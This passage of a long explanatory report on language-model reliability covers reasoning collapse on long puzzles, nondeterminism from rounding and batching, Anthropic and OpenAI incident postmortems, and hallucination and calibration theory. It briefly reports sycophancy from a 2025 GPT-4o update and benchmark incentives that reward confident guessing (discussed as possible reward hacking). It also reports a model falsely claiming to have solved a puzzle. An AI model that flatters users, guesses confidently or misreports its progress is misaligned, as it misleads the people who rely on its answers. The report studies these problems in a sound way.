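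Lawsen replied within days that the experiment was at fault. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three can't carry six or more pairs across safely, yet the models received a score of zero for not solving them. The answers to the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles were also too long for the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, the 15-disk puzzle needs roughly 328,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures.

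The criticism of River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs from a later version of their paper. They noted that most models had already failed with three pairs, a solvable case. They also dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Output limits don't explain the collapse at eight disks, because that solution takes only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early could explain incomplete answers, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first mistake in the eight-disk puzzle usually came at around move 40. The program is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it is a standard textbook exercise that the models had probably seen many times.

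Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether the length of the answers caused the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Results were worse when two copies of the model worked on the puzzle together, and the pair often moved the same disks back and forth. The researchers ran only ten trials per size on a single model, but its failure even on short requests makes it unlikely that long answers were the main problem.

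### Small errors in long tasks

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. A small model, Qwen3-4B, made 22 correct moves in the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is illegal. It continued without correcting the error, and at move 63 it claimed to have solved the puzzle, which takes at least 127 moves. The model evidently had the right method at first but lost track of where the disks were.

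Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that this kind of slip explains the collapse. At each step, the model should attend to only a few earlier tokens, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. Over a long task these small errors add up, and once their total passes a threshold, the model picks the wrong token. Let c be the length of the task, r the amount of noise, and q the number of independent directions in which the model can go wrong. Their formula for accuracy is

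accuracy = the probability that X₁² + … + X_q² < q/(r × c²)

where each X is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. As c grows, the right-hand side shrinks, so it becomes harder for the total error to stay below it. For q = 2 the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for a task of 50 steps, 63% for 100 steps and 11% for 300. The model's accuracy seems to collapse, although nothing about the way it works has changed between the short tasks and the long ones.

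The researchers tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using 200,000 prompts. In the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the labels on the disks so that the models couldn't rely on memorised solutions, and supplied a rule for finding each move. Accuracy still collapsed, and the formula fitted the decline well. The formula didn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt prescribed one method, the formula fitted again.

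Many curves fall smoothly from 1 towards 0, so a good fit doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause. A multiplication test gives the idea some further support. Gemini 2.5 Flash was prompted to label each digit with its place in the number, which should make it easier to attend to the right one. It became more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

Both sides of the dispute cite the same finding, that supplying the method doesn't prevent the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues take it as a failure of reasoning, because the model can't follow instructions it has in front of it. Raju and Netrapalli take it as evidence against such a failure, because the model had nothing left to work out. Much of the disagreement is about whether carrying out a long procedure without mistakes counts as reasoning.

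### What changes when a model can run code

Koplow and colleagues tested newer models on a different task, with and without the ability to run programs. A hidden formula combines many small logical terms. At each step, the model is given the terms found so far and 32 new examples. It must cancel out the effect of the known terms and identify the next one from 220 possibilities. Every step has one correct answer, and the prompt always contains enough information to find it. The model has more to cancel as the number of known terms grows.

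The table shows how many answers GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 got right at high reasoning effort.

| Known terms | Sol, no code | Opus, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors stopped another four of Sol's attempts with 255 terms. Even if they count as failures, its score is 88%.

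The models had to write the programs themselves, so they must have been able to work out a correct procedure. In a follow-up, two small Qwen models had a working program in their context but could no longer run it. Their accuracy on the next step was close to chance, and three opportunities to revise the answer didn't help. Accuracy depended on running the program, which suggests that these models mainly lacked a reliable way to carry out the calculation.

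This bears on the 2025 dispute. Shojaee and colleagues had banned tools to test the models' own reasoning, much as a teacher might ban software from an integration exam. That is a fair way to study reasoning, but they also doubted that a model that couldn't follow a long series of steps by itself could write complex programs or use tools reliably. On this task, at least, models that failed without tools used them almost perfectly.

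The experiment narrows the dispute but doesn't settle it. Collapse on long tasks is real and still affected strong models in 2026. But the task is artificial, and the researchers tested only three lengths, so they can't tell exactly where accuracy starts to fall. The point of collapse also varies greatly from task to task. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026), which tests long chains of simple deductions, DeepSeek-R1's error rate was below 1%, though it rose somewhat as the chains grew. Versions of DeepSeek without reasoning did far worse.

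### Unreliable reasoning is still reasoning

A silly mistake doesn't prove that a model only imitates reasoning, since people also make slips in long multiplication when they know the method. Even repeated failures show only that the model fails often under those conditions, and it may still reason correctly in other cases. Nezhurina and colleagues found that when the stronger models in the Alice study gave the right answer, the reasoning behind it was also correct, and they describe the ability as fragile rather than absent.

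Producing a famous proof is also limited evidence that a model is reliable. The model has to get the proof right only once, and people or software can then check it. Someone who asks a chatbot an everyday question usually gets a single answer and has no such check. A model that can settle an open problem can therefore still be too erratic for routine work that nobody reviews.

So a model's success on harder tasks is no substitute for testing it on the task it will be used for. A company that wants a model to calculate holiday pay should try it on many made-up employees, changing the names, dates and order of the details, and look at the worst results as well as the average. Letting the model run code would probably prevent most arithmetic errors, but it wouldn't help if the model had misread the rules, because the program would then apply the wrong rule to every employee.

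## Why can the same question get a different answer on another day?

A chatbot asked the same question, word for word, on Monday and on Thursday can give two different answers. The usual reason is sampling, which is deliberately random. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic can also change a close choice between two tokens, a fault in the service can damage the answer, or the company may have changed the model, its standing instructions or its default settings since Monday.

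A user who sees only the two answers can rarely tell whether sampling, rounding, a fault or a change to the product made them differ. Sampling and rounding make individual answers vary, usually without making the service worse on average. A fault or a product change can lower the quality of many answers for days or weeks.

Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling, but the answers may still differ because of the way computers add.

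### Rounding and server load

A computer keeps only a limited number of digits for each number, so the result of an addition can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. The sum (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10²⁰. But 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1, because the two large numbers cancel first.

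A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the order in which it adds them depends on how busy the server is. To save time, the server processes several users' requests together in a batch, on chips with many cores that work in parallel. With a large batch, each core can take one request and do a whole sum by itself. Some cores would be idle if the batch were small, so the software may then split a sum between several cores and add their partial results.

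Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. A single core working from left to right gets 1,004, rounds it to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If another core adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Small differences like this matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Each run picked the more likely token, so the first wrote "know" and the second wrote "have". The two runs then had different contexts, so all the text that followed could differ too.

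The same question can get a different answer because a server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the numbers it computes for each request. Given the same batch, a typical server produces the same results, but the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which no single user controls. Software is called batch-invariant if a request produces exactly the same numbers whatever the size of the batch. Yuan and colleagues give another popular explanation, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, so the computer adds their results in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, and points out that a graphics chip (GPU) can repeat the same large multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result each time.

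To measure this effect, the company gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed in Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers were identical.

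Both birthplaces are correct, so this split isn't evidence that rounding makes answers wrong. Yuan and colleagues tested correctness by running four small open models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The table shows the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups, first with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and then with a more precise 32-bit format.

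| Model | AIME 2024 score, BF16 (points) | AIME 2024 score, 32-bit (points) | MATH-500 score, BF16 (points) | Answer length on AIME, BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 9,190 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 211 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 119 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the 9.2-point variation amounts to about three answers. The same model's score varied by only 1 point on MATH-500, which has 500 questions. Rounding can change many individual answers while barely changing the average score on a large test, as random padding did in the experiments described earlier.

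The two reasoning models, at the top of the table, varied more. They write longer answers, which gives a close choice between tokens more chances to flip, and the researchers found that the two most likely next tokens were often nearly tied. Their answers were longer partly because the test let them write up to 32,768 tokens and the other two models only 2,048.

### What identical answers cost

Batch-invariant software is slower because it can't always use the fastest way of dividing up the work. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after an improvement to one component. The company had made little effort to optimise the batch-invariant software.

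On a shared server, one customer's demand for repeatable answers can slow down everyone else. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to go through the slower software, and the server's output fell by 56%. The paper suggests this is why companies mostly keep the repeatable mode for debugging and checking. *CoRun* (2026) measured slowdowns of up to 36 times for single matrix multiplications. It argues that full batch invariance is stricter than necessary and proposes a method based on padding, with less overhead.

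Even batch-invariant software can give different results on different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) avoids this by using only a standard arithmetic operation that every chip rounds the same way. Yuan and colleagues store the model's numbers in 16 bits to save memory but do all calculations in 32 bits, which makes flips much rarer but doesn't rule them out.

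Whether deterministic answers are worth the effort depends on the purpose. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) objects to them altogether and treats variation as central to how these models work. The objection has some merit. If a model would get a question right in nine runs out of ten, deterministic software makes it always right or always wrong on that question, at least until a change as small as an added comma. The erratic model described earlier becomes a patchy one, and a single test run no longer reveals the 10% risk. Yuan and colleagues themselves recommend measuring a model with many random runs if there is enough computing power. But engineers hunting for a fault need to reproduce it, so repeatable answers are useful to them.

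### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them in unusual detail.

The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers set up for an upcoming version with a context window of a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers sent many more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

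About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted in this period. A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user sends so many. Even at the initial rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have had a 30% chance of at least one error. In practice the errors clustered because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed none. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix to all platforms by 18 September.

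From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic gives no figure for the share of requests affected.

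The last fault also came from rounding, but it could affect more than close choices between tokens. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they rewrote the code to fix the cause. Removing it exposed a different bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

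This bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It could also come and go depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It undid the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, and then for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug there. It has since switched to an exact method that is slightly slower. Anthropic again did not publish the share of requests affected.

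Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. That can be true even though load changes individual answers through rounding. The compiler bug makes the distinction less clear because it depended on batch size, so traffic could have affected whether a request triggered it.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and a trial on a small group of users. The benchmarks missed these faults partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and partly because the scores are noisy. Suppose a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right. Chance alone can easily move its score by a point. Sending 0.8% of the questions to a bad server would lower the score by less than that, even if all of those answers were wrong. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults overlapped and produced different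 symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the live service.

### When the hardware slips

Hardware can also produce random errors. Radiation or electrical interference can flip a bit, one of the zeros and ones that make up a stored number, without lasting damage to the chip. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that GPUs have become more prone to these errors as transistors have shrunk and operating voltages have fallen.

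In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 13 million such faults in open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each run had one fault, which either changed an intermediate result in a calculation or flipped two bits of a stored weight. They flipped two bits because modern GPU memory can repair a single flipped bit.

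Performance fell by only 2.28% on average, but the largest loss was 13.09%, when a memory fault affected Qwen2.5-7B on school maths problems. On those problems, memory faults filled 13.28% of outputs with repeated or meaningless tokens, compared with about 1% for calculation faults. Most of the other damage was harder to spot. In one example, a plus sign in the second step of the working became a minus sign, and the model continued fluently to a wrong answer.

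Memory faults do more harm than calculation faults because the model reuses the damaged weight for every token, while the effect of a single bad calculation often fades in later layers. The size of the error depends on which bit flips. In BF16, one flipped bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Compressed versions of the model, which store weights in 4 or 8 bits, kept nearly all their accuracy because a flipped bit can't change their weights as much. Writing out the reasoning also helped, since the model sometimes recovered from a corrupted token.

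These figures describe what happens after a fault occurs. The study doesn't measure how often faults occur on real servers, and it treats two faults in one answer as too unlikely to test. If a fault hit one answer in a million, it would have no visible effect on a service's average accuracy, but the person who got that answer might have no reason to doubt it. The experiments also restored the damaged weight after every run. On a live server, the damage could affect every request until the software reloaded the model.

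### Three product changes in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on 23 April, traces the next wave of complaints about Claude to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, not to the servers. Developers who sent requests directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, and in internal tests medium effort seemed only slightly worse on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. The company restored the higher setting on 7 April and now calls the change a mistake.

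On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code meant to save users money and time. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context so that later steps can build on it. The change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier decisions, so it repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing stored work, which probably explains why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

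The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. When Anthropic later removed its instructions one line at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

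Anthropic has not published the share of users affected by any of the three. The deletion bug went unnoticed in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and many employees were using a different version of the program from the public. Two unrelated experiments made the bug still harder to find, and Anthropic took more than a week to identify the cause. One experiment, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public version missed it.

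Afterwards, Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code to read, but Opus 4.6 didn't. The company now wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code. It also plans to test every change to the tool's instructions on each model and introduce risky changes gradually.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, and found no single large fault (Tibo and the Codex Team, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. Performance also dropped when Codex had to summarise a long conversation several times to make room, and more sessions were reaching that point. A bug in the code that selects tokens made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

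The team also moved all OpenAI staff to the same set-up as customers and removed more than 60 switches that turned experimental features on or off. Two companies independently decided to put their staff on the customers' version, which suggests that companies often overlook differences between what their staff use and what customers use.

Sometimes the model itself changes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and praise bad ideas. According to FXStreet (2025), the company later explained that it had added user feedback as a training signal, and that this weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

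Some incidents are explained in less detail. On 14 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra began returning incomplete, malformed or unexpected content to some customers, and it continued to do so for about 11 hours. The notice, as copied by the monitoring service IsDown, gives neither the cause nor the share of requests affected. Faulty content can be harder for users to notice than requests that fail outright, as happened with a configuration error that OpenAI describes in another incident report.

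### What outsiders can't see

Customers generally can't see which server handled a request, how large the batch was or whether the company changed the model's hidden instructions, so they have trouble proving that a model has got worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that many users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, and that OpenAI denied having made significant changes.

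The 2026 dispute over Claude Code shows how much evidence from outside the company can establish. Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code straight away instead of studying it first. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* describes the argument before Anthropic published its findings. Some users pointed to falling benchmark scores, but the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of tasks and differed little on the tasks they shared. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, attributed the changes mainly to product choices such as the lower default effort.

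Laurenzo's complaint had a real basis, and the symptoms fit the three causes that Anthropic found, but the timing matches only partly. Techzine reports that Laurenzo saw reasoning become shallower from the start of the year, while the earliest of the three changes dates from March. Any decline in January or February would need another explanation, perhaps just a change in the work that Laurenzo's sessions involved.

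InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* quotes a user who suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to cut costs, and another who felt deceived because the company had changed its instructions after publishing benchmark results obtained with the old ones. Some users also found, only through detailed logs, that Claude Code handed work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected. One of them pointed out that a person at the keyboard soon notices a drop in quality, but an automated process may run three more tasks before anyone does.

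A company that depends on a hosted model can keep a fixed set of its own tasks and run each one many times, now and again a few weeks later. The spread among runs on the same day roughly shows how much sampling and rounding contribute, and a lasting shift in the average points to a fault or a change. Small shifts take a lot of testing to detect. If the true success rate falls from 80% to 77%, a simple before-and-after comparison needs about 2,900 results from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. The company would also have to test the product its staff use. All three of the 2026 changes were in Claude Code and its sister products, so a test through the API would have missed them.

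## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Repeated testing can show how often a model is wrong, but someone reading a single answer needs to know whether that answer is wrong. If a model gives a pharmacist an incorrect maximum dose of 40 mg but says it isn't sure, the pharmacist will look it up. Without the warning, the incorrect dose could end up on a label.

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. None of the answers expressed doubt, but the differences between them showed that the model was unreliable on this question.

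Models can often tell, at least roughly, which questions they are likely to get wrong. But developers train and test them in ways that reward answering anyway.

### Measuring confidence

Evaluators can ask a model to attach a probability to each answer and then check the probabilities against the results. Suppose a model answers five geography questions and gets four right, then answers five law questions and gets two right. The table shows three ways it could assign probabilities to those ten answers.

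| Confidence in geography answers | Confidence in law answers | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. In the second row, the model's stated confidence is 90% on geography, where 80% of its answers are right, and 60% on law, where 40% are right. The gaps are 10 and 20 points, so the average is 15.

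Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. In the second row, the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2, so discrimination is (12 + 5)/24 = 0.71. A model whose confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right scores 0.5.

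The Brier score is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 at 90% confidence but 0.36 at 60%. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, which is why the last row does best.

The model in the first row is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide which answers to check. The model in the second row is overconfident, but a user who knew this could read its 90% as 80% and its 60% as 40%, which would give the ratings in the third row. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because no such conversion can separate right and wrong answers that received the same rating.

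None of these figures measures hallucination directly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument, that a model could give only wrong answers, rate its confidence in each at 0%, and have no calibration error. Many users would still ignore the ratings and act on the answers.

Evidence suggests that models have useful information about their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Calibration was worse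 after the later training that turned the model into an assistant.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

Errors in the training text can lead to false answers, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which learns the probabilities of text well will generate some false statements even if all its training text is true.

Their proof compares writing a statement with judging whether one is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and the rest are false ones picked at random. To use the model as a judge, accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. If V is the number of valid statements, then

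error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures how miscalibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the real distribution of text. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small.

The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of mistake. When the judge accepts a false statement, the model must have given it a probability above 1/E, more than twice the statement's weight of 1/(2E) in the test. When the judge rejects true statements, the model has given them too little probability, and if the model is calibrated, most of the missing probability goes to false statements.

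Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. The true date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the correct ones that make up half the test. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

Under another theorem, the hallucination rate after pretraining on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, should be at least about the share of those facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. This builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen only once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model should get at least roughly 20% wrong. The exact bound includes corrections for the size of the data, so in this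 example the guaranteed minimum error rate for a perfectly calibrated model is about 18% with 100 million training examples but only 8% with a million.

The proofs of these results assume a simplified world. In the theorem about one-off facts, each question has a single right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. Real facts often come with clues. For example, the date of a painter's last pictures can help a model narrow down the year of death. But real training text also contains errors, which should push the error rate up. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments largely support the predicted relationship.

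The theorem also does little to explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Publications are usually mentioned in many places, so few of them should be one-off facts. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, which is plausible, but they don't prove it.

*Innovation* (2026) points out a limit of the earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala on which this work builds. That theory treats only what the source of the training text contains as fact, so if a model trained on Wikipedia made a true statement missing from Wikipedia, it would count as a hallucination. The newer proofs allow any division of statements into valid and false, but they still assume that the training text contains no false ones.

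OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. For example, a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every input. The two claims are compatible if "I don't know" counts as a failure to match the truth, as it presumably would under the proof's definition. A model can avoid false statements, but only by leaving some questions unanswered.

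### Why guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common scoring methods discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model with a 20% chance of being right earns an average of 0.2 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know".

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points and p is the chance of being right, a guess is worth p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Someone who wants answers only above 75% confidence should therefore set the penalty at 3. With a 20% chance of being right, guessing is now worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, and the model does better to abstain. (Kalai and colleagues originally printed the penalty for this threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version uses it.)

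Of ten influential benchmarks reviewed in "Why Language Models Hallucinate", nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, marks replies out of ten. Under its scoring instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors should get 5 or 6, so a model may still score higher by making something up than by admitting uncertainty.

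Guessing provably gets the best expected score under right-or-wrong marking, because some answer always has a chance above zero of being right. Showing that this is why models still hallucinate is much harder, because it requires evidence that developers train and select models for these scores and that the habit of guessing on tests carries over to ordinary questions. Both are likely true to some extent, but the proof does not establish either.

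Developers can resist this pressure, as OpenAI's own models show. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI still released the newer GPT-5-mini, which got fewer right (16.0%) but far fewer wrong (20.8%) and declined to answer the rest.

When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, it answered nearly every question. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. It had been right on about 43% of the questions it originally chose to answer, but it was right on only about 9% of the additional ones. GPT-5-mini could evidently tell quite well which questions it was likely to get wrong.

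Other researchers have pointed to causes outside benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, and that models used as judges tend to favour long answers, even ones with errors. If so, changing the benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites DeVilling's similar view that this kind of training rewards sounding sure over having good grounds.

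A model may invent an answer because it can't recall the fact or because training rewarded it for answering. Kalai and colleagues don't separate these causes experimentally. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tries to separate them by comparing questions about real but obscure things with questions that have no answer. The model knows about equally little in both cases, but the honest reply differs, so a difference in behaviour is easier to trace to incentives. The paper presents this as a complement to Kalai and colleagues' theory, not a correction.

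### Stating the penalty and asking twice

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers aren't penalized and decline to answer when they are heavily penalized. They tested this on SimpleQA with four models. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5's average score was 0.05 when the question didn't state the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

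The models still refused too few questions. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

The researchers also tested a simple way to catch errors. The model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. The table shows the results without a stated penalty. The error rates are calculated from the published accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1.

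| Model | Right, one answer (%) | Wrong, one answer (%) | Right, after check (%) | Wrong, after check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

For GPT-5, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and one seventh of the right ones. Most users would probably accept that trade, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers would show a loss of 7 points. Asking twice can't catch a mistake that a model makes every time, as many models did with the puzzle about Alice's brother. This may partly explain why the check removed only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's errors.

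With a stated rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. The improvement at a penalty of zero is less impressive because the model used a different method there, picking the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

The researchers acknowledge a practical weakness in the proposal. People rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a model could learn to follow stated penalties and still guess in ordinary conversations. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, points out that a model that always answers "I don't know" is not very useful either. In the same article, Vempala warns that changing the penalties during pretraining could have unwanted side effects.

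### Current models on factual recall

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test that the independent evaluation company Artificial Analysis updated in October 2026, takes one point off for each wrong answer and nothing for declining to answer. It covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Scores range from −100 to 100.

Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. The table compares Fable 5.1 with Carbon and shows what each would score if the penalty for an error were zero or 3 points. Carbon's percentages are rounded and were calculated from its published score and hallucination rate.

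| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or partial (%) | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 59 | 54 | 45 |

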